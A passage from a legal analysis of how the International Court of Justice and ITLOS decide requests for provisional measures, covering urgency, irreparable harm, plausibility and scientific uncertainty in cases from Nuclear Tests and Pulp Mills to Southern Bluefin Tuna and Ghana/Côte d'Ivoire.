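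Uruguay had argued that the Court should measure urgency by how imminent the harmful activity was, and not necessarily the harm itself, since the blockades had already begun even if they had not yet harmed the mill. The Court did not adopt this test. It would help applicants who face a hazard that builds up gradually, but it would also have helped Argentina in 2006, when construction had already begun and the pollution was still a year away.

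### Why did Australia succeed and Argentina fail?

| | *Nuclear Tests* (1973) | *Pulp Mills* (2006) | *Pulp Mills* (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Australia | Argentina | Uruguay |
| What it wanted to stop | Atmospheric nuclear tests | Construction of two mills | Roadblocks |
| When the harm could begin | At the next test, possibly very soon | Mainly when the mills opened, in 2007 and 2008 | Already, according to Uruguay |
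| What the Court found | The material did not exclude irreparable damage | No evidence that pollution would be irreparable | Construction of the mill was continuing |
| Result | Granted, 8–6 | Refused, 14–1 | Refused, 14–1 |

Timing explains much of the difference between the first two cases. An atmospheric test releases its fallout at once, so the Court would have had no later opportunity to prevent the damage. A mill must be permitted and built before it operates, which is when most of the danger arises. Judges can ask for better evidence when they expect to have another opportunity to intervene. They may also have been influenced by the respondents' openness, since France would not reveal its plans, while Uruguay offered to monitor the river jointly with Argentina.

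The Court resolved scientific uncertainty against France in *Nuclear Tests* in 1973 and against Argentina in *Pulp Mills* in 2006. Timing does not explain the difference. If the Court had again asked only whether the evidence excluded irreparable damage, Argentina would probably have met the irreparable harm requirement, because nobody could rule out lasting harm from the effluent. The Court did not mention *Nuclear Tests* when it assessed the damage to the river.

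Two explanations seem likely. France did not appear, so nobody challenged Australia's evidence at the hearings. And by 2006 the Court's orders were binding, which was Judge Abraham's reason for wanting more scrutiny in *Pulp Mills*. The Court may therefore have begun to demand more evidence of harm as well as of rights. Roy's *I.C.J. maintains high evidentiary standard in granting requests* describes the 2007 order in those terms. ITLOS had dealt with scientific uncertainty in its own way in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases of 1999.

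### Does graver harm need a lower probability?

The Court has never given a percentage for a "real" risk, and none of these orders contains a rule that the required probability falls as the harm becomes worse. Such a rule would make sense in principle. Suppose one factory has a 30 per cent chance of killing a season's fish, and another has a 2 per cent chance of destroying the fishery for ever. If the permanent loss is as bad as losing fifty seasons, the expected loss is 0.3 of a season from the first factory and one season from the second, so the second factory poses the more serious risk even though its harm is less likely.

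The irreparability condition already excludes some less serious harms. The owner of the first factory can probably pay for the lost season, so a court would have little reason to stop the factory before judgment. But once a harm counts as irreparable, the Court's formula does not distinguish a small harm from an enormous one.

The cases fit a sliding scale only loosely. People feared radiation more than pulp effluent, and the Court asked for less proof that it would cause harm. But differences in timing and in the legal force of the orders could also explain the results. In 2006 the Court stressed the importance of the environment, quoting its earlier statement that the environment involves the health of people "including generations unborn", but it still refused the measures because Argentina lacked evidence.

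The main objection to a sliding scale is that an applicant could make up for almost any lack of evidence by describing a large enough disaster. The word "real" in the current formula seems to guard against this by requiring some evidence of danger, however terrible the outcome would be. Above that minimum, judges could reasonably accept a lower probability when the harm would be graver, and some may already do so without writing it down.

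### Mexico v. Ecuador: a promise removes the urgency

A respondent can defeat a request for provisional measures by promising to respect the rights at stake. In December 2023 Jorge Glas, a former vice-president of Ecuador with two criminal convictions, took refuge in the Mexican embassy in Quito. On 5 April 2024 Mexico announced that it had granted him asylum. That night, armed Ecuadorian officers entered the embassy, restrained its deputy head and took Glas away. Mexico broke off relations, withdrew its diplomats and, six days after the raid, sued Ecuador at the ICJ. It asked the Court to order Ecuador to protect the empty embassy and the diplomats' homes, including the property and archives inside, and to let Mexico clear them.

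Ecuador promised three times to protect the buildings and archives, allow Mexico to remove its belongings and do nothing to aggravate the dispute. It did so in a note to Mexico on 9 April, in a letter to the Court on 19 April and at the hearing on 1 May. It also argued that the raid had been an isolated incident aimed only at capturing Glas. Mexico was not reassured, because hours before the raid Ecuador's foreign ministry had promised in a press release to protect the embassy.

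The Court found that Ecuador's assurances covered Mexico's concerns. Because Ecuador's representative had given them publicly before the Court and without conditions, they were legally binding, and the Court presumed that Ecuador would keep them in good faith. This presumption goes back to the 1974 *Nuclear Tests* judgments, where the Court held that a state's unilateral declaration can bind it. The judges concluded unanimously that there was "at present no urgency" and refused the measures.

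Relying on Ecuador's commitment was more reasonable than the broken promise of 5 April may suggest. A formal commitment to the Court is more serious than a press release, and Ecuador already had Glas, so it had much less reason to enter the embassy again. Mexico also got most of what it wanted, because Ecuador was legally obliged to do nearly everything the measures would have required, and the ICJ recorded the wording of the commitment in its order.

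Assurances do not always prevent provisional measures. In *Timor-Leste v. Australia*, the Court considered Australia's undertaking about the seized documents and still ordered measures. An assurance is probably most useful when it covers everything the applicant has asked for and the respondent gives up little by keeping it. Uruguay could promise to monitor the river, but promising to stop building would have conceded Argentina's whole request.

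### Nicaragua v. Germany: what Germany was actually sending

On 1 March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany, alleging that it had failed to prevent genocide in Gaza and had assisted Israel with military equipment (Nicholson 2024, *ICJ Declines to Indicate Provisional Measures Against Germany*). Nicaragua asked the Court to order Germany to stop arms sales to Israel and resume funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Germany relied on its own conduct in response.

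Germany's figures made its exports look much less dangerous than Nicaragua had suggested. The ICJ (2024) noted that Germany had granted only four licences for "war weapons". Two were for training ammunition, one for propellant charges for test purposes and one for 3,000 portable anti-tank weapons. Germany said that 98 per cent of the licences it had granted since 7 October 2023 were for other military equipment. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Order of 30 April 2024* (2024), Germany had not yet decided on an Israeli request for tank ammunition, and a submarine still needed one of its two licences.

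The Court refused the measures by fifteen votes to one but also rejected Germany's request to dismiss the case, as ICTJ's *ICJ Rejects Emergency Measures Over German Arms Exports to Israel* (2024) reports. The case therefore continued, unlike Sudan's case against the UAE.

The facts support the refusal, but less strongly than the percentage suggests. A count of licences does not measure how much harm the exports could do, since a single licence covered 3,000 anti-tank weapons. The pending request for tank ammunition meant the situation could also change quickly. Germany's record showed little immediate danger in April 2024, but that record was not a commitment about future conduct, such as Ecuador had given.

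A more basic weakness of the order is that the Court did not say which condition Nicaragua had failed to meet. It listed the facts and concluded that the circumstances did not require measures, leaving several judges to explain why in their own opinions. According to Verfassungsblog, Judges Iwasawa, Cleveland and Sebutinde took the missing conditions to be irreparable prejudice and urgency.

### Equatorial Guinea v. France: can the Court choose its condition?

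Foysal's charge that the Court now picks which conditions to discuss rests on three refusals. The most recent is the best test of the charge. It concerns a building on the avenue Foch in Paris that Equatorial Guinea had once claimed as its embassy. The Court rejected that claim in 2020. A French court had already convicted the son of Equatorial Guinea's president of money laundering and confiscated the building, and its decision became final in 2021. Equatorial Guinea then sued France again, this time under the UN Convention against Corruption. It argued that France had to return the building because the money for it had come from Equatorial Guinea's treasury.

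In June 2025 French officials entered the building and changed some of the locks as they prepared to sell it. Equatorial Guinea asked the Court to prevent the sale and restore its access. Its case on urgency was fairly strong, because the French agency in charge was required to sell and a buyer might be hard to remove later.

In *Request relating to the Return of Property Confiscated in Criminal Proceedings* (2025), the ICJ did not consider urgency. It held that it was "not bound to follow any particular sequence" and began with plausibility. The convention requires a state in France's position to "give priority consideration" to returning property to the requesting state, returning it to its earlier legitimate owners or compensating the victims. The Court thought this wording suggested that France had some discretion. It concluded that Equatorial Guinea had not shown a plausible right to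 the building, and on 12 September it refused the measures by thirteen votes to two.

Some of Foysal's objections to such shortcuts are practical. If an applicant makes a second request, the Court may have to examine all the conditions it skipped, so the shortcut may save no time. The parties also learn less about how the judges see the case. In the dispute over the building, both states had argued at length about jurisdiction and got no answer. Judge Tladi had defended flexibility in Nicaragua's case, writing in *Declaration of Judge Tladi* that the conditions were not a "box-ticking" exercise. But in 2025 he complained that it was arbitrary to begin and end with one condition without justifying the choice.

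Judge Nolte raises a deeper objection in his declaration in *Mexico v. Ecuador*. He argues that the Court must establish prima facie jurisdiction first, because even refusing a request requires it to assess a state's conduct, and it needs that state's consent to do so. He adds that if Mexico had returned with an urgent request and the Court had then found that it lacked prima facie jurisdiction, it would have been admitting that it should have refused the first request on that ground. The Court had skipped the question of jurisdiction before, in a 1976 dispute between Greece and Turkey and in the *Lockerbie* cases of 1992, but Nolte thinks it had a special reason then, because the UN Security Council was dealing with the same disputes.

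The Court defends this on the ground that the conditions are cumulative, so a request that fails one must be refused. If Equatorial Guinea had no plausible right to the building, even an imminent sale could not justify provisional measures. CEBRI's *International Court of Justice denies provisional measures in Mexico v Ecuador* attributes the shortcut to procedural economy, and Nolte accepts that economy can sometimes justify leaving parts of plausibility undecided when a request is clearly not urgent.

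But the choice of condition affects the parties even when it does not affect the result. Mexico's request failed on urgency, which leaves largely open whether the raid was lawful, while the Court's finding against Equatorial Guinea on plausibility already indicates that the country's reading of the convention seems weak. One expert told Courthouse News that the Court may have gone further into the merits than necessary. Cecily Rose of Leiden University found the Court's reading of the convention convincing, but thought it meant that Equatorial Guinea probably had a very weak case.

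On balance, the Court was justified in refusing measures because the conditions are cumulative, but it should have explained its refusals more fully. A short finding on jurisdiction would take the judges little effort, and Nolte needed only a few sentences to show that they could have made one in Mexico's case. Of the three orders, *Nicaragua v. Germany* most deserves the criticism, because the Court did not say which condition was not met, whereas in *Equatorial Guinea v. France* it at least named the condition and gave its reason.

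### Which part of the test is low?

The phrase "low threshold" describes plausibility at its most lenient, as in *Belgium v. Senegal*, where a possible interpretation of a treaty was enough. The Court rejected Equatorial Guinea's interpretation after "closely examining" the arguments, so even legal plausibility is not always easy to show.

The phrase poorly describes the conditions about harm. Only *Nuclear Tests* set a very low standard of probability, and that order passed by a margin of two votes. Among the other five requests, no refusal had more than two dissenters. These cases are too few and too selectively chosen to give a success rate, but they show that applicants with serious complaints can fail because the harm is too distant, concerns the wrong right or has become less likely after a promise.

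An applicant must meet every condition, which raises the threshold further. If it had an 80 per cent chance of satisfying each of the five, and the chances were independent, it would obtain an order only about a third of the time. In practice the conditions overlap, so the real figure would differ, but a request that looks strong on every point can still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

A lenient plausibility test is easier to defend when the harm test is strict. Judges who act on an unproven claim will sometimes restrict a state that has done nothing wrong. Requiring irreparable harm and urgency limits that risk to cases where waiting for proof could destroy the right in dispute. Anyone who uses the Court's plausibility standard as a reason to halt an activity, but omits these two conditions, is applying a much weaker test than the Court does.

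## Southern Bluefin Tuna: acting under scientific uncertainty

In 1999, Australia and New Zealand asked ITLOS to stop Japan from catching extra southern bluefin tuna for research. The two sides' scientists disagreed about whether the research did any harm, so ITLOS faced disputed science, as the ICJ did in *Nuclear Tests* and *Pulp Mills*. ITLOS found that it could not settle the scientific question, but it still ordered provisional measures.

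### The extra catch

Southern bluefin tuna spawn in a single area south of Java and then spread through the southern oceans, so several countries' fleets fish the same stock. According to Hayashi's *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases*, the world catch peaked at more than 81,000 tonnes in 1961. Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed on a joint annual limit of 38,650 tonnes in 1985 and had cut it to 11,750 by 1989. Japan's share was 6,065 tonnes, Australia's 5,265 and New Zealand's 420.

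In 1993 the three states signed a convention that set up a commission to decide the species' quotas by unanimous vote. The commission kept the 1989 figures through 1997. It aimed to bring the breeding stock back to its 1980 level by 2020.

Japan came to believe that the stock was recovering and that the quotas could rise. Australia and New Zealand thought the number of breeding adults was still falling and that the stock could recover only if the three states kept restraining their catches. Part of the disagreement was about when the fish mature. Japanese scientists tended to put the age at eight years, while Australian scientists put it at twelve or later. A tuna hatched in 1989, when the quotas reached their lowest level, would have been breeding by 1997 on the Japanese estimate, but not before 2001 on the Australian one.

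The commission could set quotas only by unanimous agreement, and its members did not agree on any for 1998 or 1999. The applicants argued that the old quotas still applied, while Japan argued that no state was subject to a quota it had not accepted.

In 1996 Australia, Japan and New Zealand accepted that experimental fishing could help them measure the stock, provided they designed the programme together and it did not endanger the target for 2020. They could not agree on a design. In July and August 1998 Japan ran a pilot programme alone and took 1,464 tonnes on top of its old quota, an increase of about 24 per cent. Talks on a joint programme failed the following spring, and on 1 June 1999 Japan began the first season of a three-year programme.

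Hayashi, who had co-signed a legal memorandum for Japan in the case, also records Japan's complaints. Japan said that Australia and New Zealand had not fairly considered its proposals for a joint programme, and that Australia had refused to sign the agreement that would have let Japanese vessels fish for other species in Australian waters and visit Australian ports.

On 15 July 1999 Australia and New Zealand began arbitration under UNCLOS. They asked Japan to accept interim measures, waited the two weeks that Article 290(5) requires, and filed requests with ITLOS on 30 July. They wanted Japan to end its experimental fishing immediately and keep to its old quota, minus its experimental catch from 1998 and 1999. They also wanted all three states to follow the precautionary principle and do nothing that would aggravate the dispute or prejudice its outcome.

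Japan replied that the disagreement was scientific rather than legal, and that any legal dispute came under the 1993 convention, which had no compulsory procedure for settling disputes. Japan asked that, if ITLOS ordered any measures, it send the parties back to negotiate for six months and then refer any remaining disagreements to a panel of independent scientists.

### What the scientists disagreed about

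In its order of 27 August 1999 in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases*, ITLOS dealt first with jurisdiction. It found that the parties disagreed about law as well as science, and that the UNCLOS duties to cooperate in conserving migratory fish "appear to afford a basis" for the arbitrators' jurisdiction. It then turned to the state of the stock.

The parties agreed that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history, and that this was "a cause for serious biological concern". They also told the judges that commercial fishing would continue for the rest of 1999 and beyond. Countries that had not joined the 1993 convention had greatly increased their catches since 1996.

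Two questions remained in dispute:

- Was the stock recovering? Japan saw an upward trend in the data, and the applicants did not.
- Did the experiment endanger it? Japan said that the programme posed no further threat and was needed for a more reliable estimate of the stock's ability to recover. The applicants said that the extra catch could endanger the stock's existence.

The judges were unlikely to resolve either question in the nine days between the start of the hearings and the order. In a footnote to his separate opinion, Judge Laing listed more than a dozen points on which eminent scientists held "diametrically opposed opinions", including how many young fish were joining the stock and how fast juveniles were dying.

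### From "prudence and caution" to urgency

ITLOS set out its central reasoning in four short paragraphs. It wrote that the parties "should in the circumstances act with prudence and caution" so that effective conservation measures would prevent serious harm to the stock (para. 77), and it urged them to work harder to cooperate with the other countries that fished for the tuna (para. 78). It noted scientific uncertainty about which measures were needed, and the parties' disagreement over whether the existing ones had improved the stock (para. 79). Although it accepted that it could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", it found that measures should be taken "as a matter of urgency" to preserve the parties' rights and avert further deterioration of the stock (para. 80).

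ITLOS did not explain how it got from the uncertainty in paragraph 79 to the urgency in paragraph 80. Uncertainty alone cannot justify the step, because it is equally consistent with a harmless experiment. The agreed depletion of the stock makes the conclusion reasonable, because wrongly refusing to limit the catch would be harder to correct than wrongly limiting it. If Japan was right, a limit would deprive it of some fish and some data for a season or two, and many of the fish would still be in the sea. If the applicants were right and ITLOS did nothing, the extra fishing would further reduce a stock that was already at a record low.

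This also distinguishes the case from *Pulp Mills*, where Argentina and Uruguay disagreed about whether the river would suffer serious damage at all. Japan accepted that the tuna stock was in a bad state and disputed only whether it was still declining and how Japan's own programme would affect it. The tuna order is therefore weaker authority for acting when the parties dispute whether the danger exists.

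The comparison of mistakes leaves out one drawback of stopping Japan's programme. The programme was supposed to reduce the uncertainty, so stopping it could prolong the disagreement that had brought the parties before ITLOS. Japan argued that an interruption would damage the programme's scientific validity and make the data already collected less valuable. According to *Separate Opinion of Judge Laing*, concern for the convenience of all the parties was why ITLOS did not order the 1999 programme to end early.

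### Judge Treves: each step of a decline

ITLOS was acting under Article 290(5), so it could prescribe measures only if they were too urgent to wait for the arbitrators. Judge Treves voted for the order but thought its reasons for urgency needed developing. He begins his argument in *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves* by conceding that a collapse of the stock in the months before the arbitrators could act was "uncertain and unlikely".

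Treves located the urgency in the stock's trend towards collapse. Each step in the deterioration could count as "serious harm" because of its cumulative effect. Nobody disputed that the stock had been declining for years, but it was uncertain whether it had recently improved. ITLOS therefore had to assess urgency with prudence and caution. Treves thought the urgency requirement was met only on that precautionary view, and he regretted that ITLOS had not said so openly.

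The argument deals with a real weakness in the usual idea of urgency. If an extra catch removes 2 per cent of a breeding stock every year, no single season looks like a disaster, yet a third of the stock is gone after twenty seasons. A court that waits for the stock to collapse will find no urgency in any of the earlier seasons.

Treves could rely on "serious harm" because Article 290 allows measures to protect the marine environment, and ITLOS had held that conserving fish is part of protecting it. He considered serious harm to the stock the appropriate standard even though the applicants were asserting their own rights, since those rights concerned conserving the same fish. At the ICJ, an applicant would have had to show irreparable prejudice. Laing went further, concluding that ITLOS had not adopted irreparability as its test. He thought the key question under Article 290 was whether measures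 were appropriate.

Laing also agreed with Australia's lawyers that urgency concerns the activity causing the harm and "not necessarily the harm itself". Uruguay made the same argument about the Argentine roadblocks in 2007, without success.

Taken alone, Treves's reasoning about cumulative harm could justify closing the whole fishery. Every tuna caught adds slightly to the decline, and the 1,464 tonnes of the 1998 pilot were only about an eighth of the three states' ordinary quotas. The last agreed quotas supplied a limit, because all three states had once accepted that level of fishing. Without such a figure, a court would have to decide for itself how much cumulative harm is tolerable.

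### Judge Vukas: no urgency

Judge Vukas voted against every measure. He accepted that the arbitrators had prima facie jurisdiction and shared the concern for the tuna, but he thought the matter could wait for the arbitral tribunal, which he expected to be in place before the end of the year. He pointed out that Japan's 1999 programme was due to end by 31 August, four days after the order, so an order to stop it immediately would affect perhaps a hundred tonnes of fish and have "only a symbolic value" (Vukas, 1999, *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vukas*).

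Vukas also relied on the applicants' own behaviour. Australia and New Zealand said the stock was in danger, but neither proposed to reduce its regular catch in the remaining months of 1999. He concluded that nobody fishing for the tuna behaved as if those months were decisive for its survival.

ITLOS only partly answered the question of timing. It noted that Japan had made a "clear commitment" to end the 1999 programme by 31 August but had promised nothing about later years. Unlike Ecuador's assurances to Mexico, Japan's commitment left much of the request uncovered. But the earlier programmes had started in July 1998 and June 1999, so if the next one followed the same pattern, the arbitrators would probably have had time to deal with it themselves.

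The better reason for acting in August was the commercial fishing still to come that year. By counting the 1999 experimental catch against Japan's quota, ITLOS could reduce how much Japan caught in the autumn, before the arbitrators were ready to act. This reasoning, which the order does not set out, answers Vukas's point that the experiment was nearly over.

His point about the applicants is less persuasive. They were asking Japan to return to a limit they themselves were observing, which is consistent with thinking that any catch above it was dangerous. It does suggest that they considered the danger gradual, as Treves did.

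### What ITLOS ordered

ITLOS prescribed six measures, to apply until the arbitral tribunal's decision. Each was addressed to Australia, Japan and New Zealand alike.

| Measure | Vote | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Take no action that might aggravate or extend the dispute | 20–2 | Vukas, Eiriksson |
| (b) Take no action that might prejudice the carrying out of the arbitrators' decision | 20–2 | Vukas, Eiriksson |
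| (c) Keep annual catches to the last agreed levels, unless the three agree otherwise: Australia 5,265 tonnes, Japan 6,065, New Zealand 420. The 1999 experimental catch counts in calculating the catches for 1999 and 2000 | 18–4 | Zhao, Yamamoto, Vukas, Warioba |
| (d) Conduct no experimental fishing that takes tuna, unless the other parties agree or the catch counts against the national quota | 20–2 | Yamamoto, Vukas |
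| (e) Resume negotiations without delay on conserving and managing the tuna | 21–1 | Vukas |
| (f) Make further efforts to reach agreement with others that fish for the tuna | 20–2 | Vukas, Warioba |

Each state also had to report by 6 October 1999 on how it was complying. ITLOS used "shall" for the first four measures and "should" for the two on negotiation. Laing doubted that the measure on reaching agreement with other fishing countries would do much good, given its wording.

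The order restricted Japan much less than the applicants had asked.

- It did not stop the fishery. The three states could still catch 11,750 tonnes a year between them.
- It did not ban experiments. Japan could run one alone if it stayed within its quota.
- It did not make Japan give back the 1998 pilot catch of 1,464 tonnes. The applicants had asked ITLOS to deduct the experimental catches of both years, but it counted only that of 1999.
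- It did not find, even provisionally, that Japan had broken the law.

The measures were formally even-handed, but the catch limits and the rule on experiments mainly affected Japan, because only Japan was exceeding the old quotas and running its own programme. Judge ad hoc Shearer, whom Australia and New Zealand had jointly chosen, would have preferred a direct order to Japan alone, with a finding that it was prima facie in breach. In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Shearer* (1999), he complained that ITLOS had behaved "less as a court of law and more as an agency of diplomacy".

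His criticism is fair on the facts, since nobody denied that Japan had fished above the last agreed quota without the others' consent. But the arbitrators had to decide whether that quota still bound Japan, and equal limits allowed ITLOS to protect the fish without deciding that question.

Other judges objected to the general measures. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Eiriksson* (1999) opposed the first two because a state could not be sure which acts they covered. It was unclear, for example, whether Australia would aggravate the dispute by refusing to let Japanese fishing vessels into its ports. The opinion supported the other four measures, which had clear and specific objectives.

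Shearer also thought that ITLOS could not have closed the entire fishery or halved the quotas, even if the evidence had alarmed it more, because no party had asked for either. Under Article 290(3), a court may order measures only at the request of a party and after hearing the parties. It can adapt a request or grant part of it, but in his view it cannot order a completely different remedy. He contrasted this with the ICJ, whose power under Article 41 does not depend on a request.

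### A principle or an approach?

The applicants had asked ITLOS to make all three states follow the precautionary principle. According to Laing, the principle's main idea is that where there is serious risk to the environment, a lack of complete proof should not prevent action to reduce that risk. States had endorsed a version of this in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Whether the principle was also a binding rule of customary international law was disputed, and Japan denied that it was.

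ITLOS did not include the requested measure or use the word "precautionary" in its own reasoning, but commentators have treated the case as a landmark on the precautionary principle. Schiffman (2005) calls it a "rare judicial pronouncement" on applying the principle to marine conservation and credits the opinions of Laing, Treves and Shearer with helping to define a precautionary approach.

The three judges agreed that ITLOS had been precautionary, but none treated the precautionary principle as settled law. Laing thought the material before ITLOS was not enough to determine whether customary law recognised the principle. He preferred to say that ITLOS had adopted a precautionary "approach", which leaves more flexibility. Shearer explained that the difference matters for fishing because scientists are nearly always uncertain about fish stocks, so a strict principle against acting without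 proof of safety could forbid fishing altogether.

Treves avoided the question of custom by arguing that caution is inherent in provisional measures, because they are meant to keep the facts from changing before the final decision. He noted that the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese names for them refer to caution (*medidas cautelares* in Spanish). The argument is attractive, but it does not show how much evidence of danger a court needs. The ICJ's measures have the same purpose, yet the Court refused Argentina's request for lack of evidence.

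Read literally, paragraph 77 of the order is about how cautiously the parties should act, not how judges should weigh evidence. Treves noticed this, and it is the best argument against treating the order as an application of the precautionary principle. Yet ITLOS could hardly have found urgency in paragraph 80 without being cautious itself. It probably acted cautiously in this case, based on the parties' agreement that the stock was depleted, without adopting a rule for other cases.

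The tribunal also did not require Japan to prove that the experiment was safe. Some versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof to whoever carries out the risky activity. Laing found that the order did not explicitly do this, and thought that such questions should wait for the merits where possible.

### No test of plausibility

ITLOS did not require plausible rights in its 1999 order, and the ICJ did not expressly require them until 2009. After finding prima facie jurisdiction, ITLOS turned to urgency and the need for measures. The order is therefore not a precedent for what "plausible" means, although lawyers can use it as evidence of how a court may treat disputed science.

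The applicants would probably have passed the test anyway. UNCLOS expressly requires states to cooperate in conserving migratory fish, which satisfies the legal reading. All three states fished for the tuna and were parties to the convention, which satisfies the factual reading. Even on the breach reading, Japan's catch above the old quota, taken without the others' consent, was at least some evidence of a failure to cooperate. The hard scientific questions were about harm, and a low threshold for rights would not have helped answer them.

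### The arbitrators revoke the order

Stephen Schwebel, a former president of the ICJ, chaired the five-member Annex VII tribunal. On 4 August 2000 the tribunal decided by four votes to one that it had no jurisdiction.

The arbitrators agreed with ITLOS that the dispute concerned UNCLOS as well as the 1993 convention, rejecting Japan's argument that it arose only under the convention. But Article 281 of UNCLOS allows states that have agreed on their own way of settling a dispute to exclude the compulsory procedures. Under Article 16 of the 1993 convention, a dispute could go to the ICJ or to arbitration only if every party to the dispute consented. The majority took this to exclude compulsory arbitration, although the article did not say so expressly. Sir Kenneth Keith, whom the applicants had appointed, dissented.

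A year earlier, Shearer had read the two articles the other way and called the arbitrators' jurisdiction "clearly established", and even Vukas had accepted that it existed prima facie. Japan had therefore spent more than eleven months under binding restrictions in a case that the arbitrators had no power to decide.

The arbitrators unanimously revoked the provisional measures from the day of the award, but added that the parties could not disregard the effects the order had already had. Because the arbitrators lacked jurisdiction, they did not decide whether Japan had breached its duty to conserve the tuna or which side had been right about the stock.

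## Later ITLOS cases: cooperation orders and partial stops

After the tuna order of 1999, states kept asking ITLOS to halt activities they considered dangerous or unlawful, but it rarely granted everything they asked for. In two cases it let the activity continue and ordered both states to share information about the danger. In others it ordered the respondent to stop part of its activity. In 2015 its judges began to require that the rights claimed be plausible, as the ICJ had done since 2009.

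### MOX Plant: consultation without a halt

In October 2001 the United Kingdom authorised a plant at Sellafield, on the English coast of the Irish Sea, to make mixed oxide (MOX) nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. It planned to start the plant around 20 December. Ireland began an Annex VII arbitration on 25 October, and two weeks later asked ITLOS to suspend the authorisation and stop all related movements of radioactive material through British waters.

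Ireland argued that some radioactive discharge into the sea was certain once plutonium entered the plant, and that the danger from accidents and terrorist attacks would grow. It said that starting the plant was close to irreversible, because cutting off the plutonium afterwards would not restore the earlier situation. Ireland also complained that the United Kingdom had not updated its environmental assessment since 1993. It argued that the precautionary principle required the United Kingdom to show that the plant would do no harm.

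The United Kingdom answered that its evidence showed the risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small" and that Ireland had no proof of serious harm. It said the start-up was reversible but admitted that decommissioning would be technically and financially difficult. It also promised that the plant would cause no additional sea shipments of radioactive material and that no MOX fuel would leave it before October 2002.

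In *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), ITLOS put these promises on record and found that the situation was not urgent enough to justify the measures Ireland requested "in the short period before the constitution" of the arbitral tribunal. It did not assess how large the risk was or decide who had to prove it. It also did not explain why starting the plant in December would not be the harmful step that Ireland described.

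ITLOS then ordered something neither side had requested. It called the duty to cooperate a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution and found that "prudence and caution", its phrase from the tuna case, required the two states to exchange information. It unanimously ordered them to cooperate and to enter into consultations at once in order to:

- exchange further information about the possible consequences for the Irish Sea of commissioning the plant;
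- monitor the risks or effects of its operation for the Irish Sea;
- devise, as appropriate, measures to prevent any marine pollution that might result from its operation.

Both states had to report by 17 December, three days before the planned start. In a separate opinion, one judge asked why the parties had to consult "forthwith" if the matter was not urgent enough for a suspension.

The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different rights. A right to be consulted loses much of its value once the plant is running, so it may need immediate protection even if the pollution would take years to build up. The ICJ gave this point little weight in *Pulp Mills*. But the ITLOS order did not make the plant's opening depend on the consultations, so the United Kingdom could consult Ireland, report to ITLOS and still open the plant on schedule.

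### Land Reclamation: a joint study of the danger

Two years later Malaysia asked ITLOS to make Singapore suspend land reclamation in and around the Straits of Johor, which separate the two countries. Malaysia said the works at Tuas encroached on waters it claimed. It also said the works there and around the island of Pulau Tekong were altering currents, depositing sediment and damaging its coast and fisheries. Singapore replied that its own studies had found no serious effects and that Malaysia had not shown any.

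In its order of 8 October 2003, ITLOS found no urgency in Malaysia's claim to the territorial waters. On the environment, it concluded only that harmful effects "cannot be excluded". This is close to the ICJ's wording in *Nuclear Tests*, where a possibility of damage was enough for a measure against the testing itself. ITLOS used the possibility to justify finding out more. It unanimously ordered the two states to consult at once in order to:

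- set up a group of independent experts to study the effects of the works within a year and propose ways to deal with any harm;
- have the experts prepare an early interim report on Area D, a part of the Pulau Tekong works that particularly worried Malaysia;
- exchange information regularly and assess the risks;
- carry out the commitments they had made at the hearing, and seek a prompt agreement on temporary measures for Area D, including suspension or adjustment if necessary.

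ITLOS also directed Singapore not to carry out the works in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment, taking special account of the experts' reports.

This went well beyond the order in *MOX Plant* because it gave the consultations a neutral source of evidence and a deadline. The direction to Singapore also meant that an alarming report could lead to restrictions on the works without a new order. Singapore would judge, at least at first, what the report required, but it would have found it hard to defend ignoring independent experts it had helped to appoint.

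A study is a sensible response to weak evidence when the activity can still be changed after the experts finish. Singapore had promised to take no irreversible step in building a stone embankment around Area D during the year-long study, so there would still be time to act on the findings. After the experts reported, the two governments settled the case in 2005, and Singapore agreed to alter the shoreline it was building at Area D. The same order would be much less useful against a hazard like an atmospheric nuclear test, which could cause harm before the experts began their work.

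### Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire: no new wells

In 2014 Ghana brought a case to fix its sea boundary with Côte d'Ivoire, and the two states agreed to have a five-member Special Chamber of ITLOS decide it. Ghana had long licensed oil companies to work in part of the disputed area. It argued that both states had for decades treated a line equidistant from their coasts as the boundary. Côte d'Ivoire claimed a line further east and in early 2015 asked the Special Chamber to suspend Ghana's oil operations until it decided the case.

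Côte d'Ivoire's judge ad hoc in the chamber was Judge Abraham, whose 2006 opinion had led the ICJ to test plausibility. The chamber adopted the test in its order of 25 April 2015. According to *Introductory Note*, an overview of the year's ITLOS decisions, this was the first time the test appeared in the tribunal's case law. The chamber found that Côte d'Ivoire had presented enough material to show that its rights in the disputed area were plausible, without comparing the strength of the two claims.

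Côte d'Ivoire then had to show irreparable harm. Its environmental argument failed because it had too little evidence that Ghana's operations created an imminent risk of serious harm to the sea. The chamber did accept its argument about sovereignty, because drilling permanently alters the seabed and subsoil, and no payment could restore them if the area turned out to be Ivorian. The chamber applied similar reasoning to geological information, since a state cannot recover the advantage of knowing what is under its own seabed after a rival has used that knowledge.

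This reasoning could have supported a full suspension, but the chamber also considered how that would affect Ghana. Suspending work at existing wells could cause Ghana and its licensed companies considerable financial loss. It could also endanger the sea, mainly because unattended equipment would deteriorate. In its summary of the order, ITLOS (2015) described a full suspension as an "undue burden" on Ghana that would also prejudice the rights Ghana claimed. The chamber therefore barred new drilling but allowed work at existing wells to continue.

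| Côte d'Ivoire's request | The Special Chamber's order |
|---|---|
| Suspend all current oil exploration and exploitation in the disputed area | Ghana must ensure that no new drilling takes place there, by Ghana or under its control |
| Grant no new oil permits there | No ban on permits |
| Prevent the use of exploration data to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment | Granted, except for data already public |
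| Preserve the seabed, the subsoil and the waters above | Ghana must monitor all its activities strictly and continuously, and both states must prevent serious harm to the marine environment and cooperate to that end |
| Take no unilateral step that might prejudice Côte d'Ivoire's rights or aggravate the dispute | Both states must cooperate and take no unilateral action that might aggravate the dispute |

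All five judges supported the measures. The order left Ghana's main project in the area largely unaffected. Tullow Oil's *Ghana and Côte d’Ivoire Maritime Boundary Arbitration Update* (2015), issued two days later, reported that the company's TEN project was over 55 per cent complete, with all ten wells needed for first oil already drilled. Tullow still expected to start production in mid-2016.

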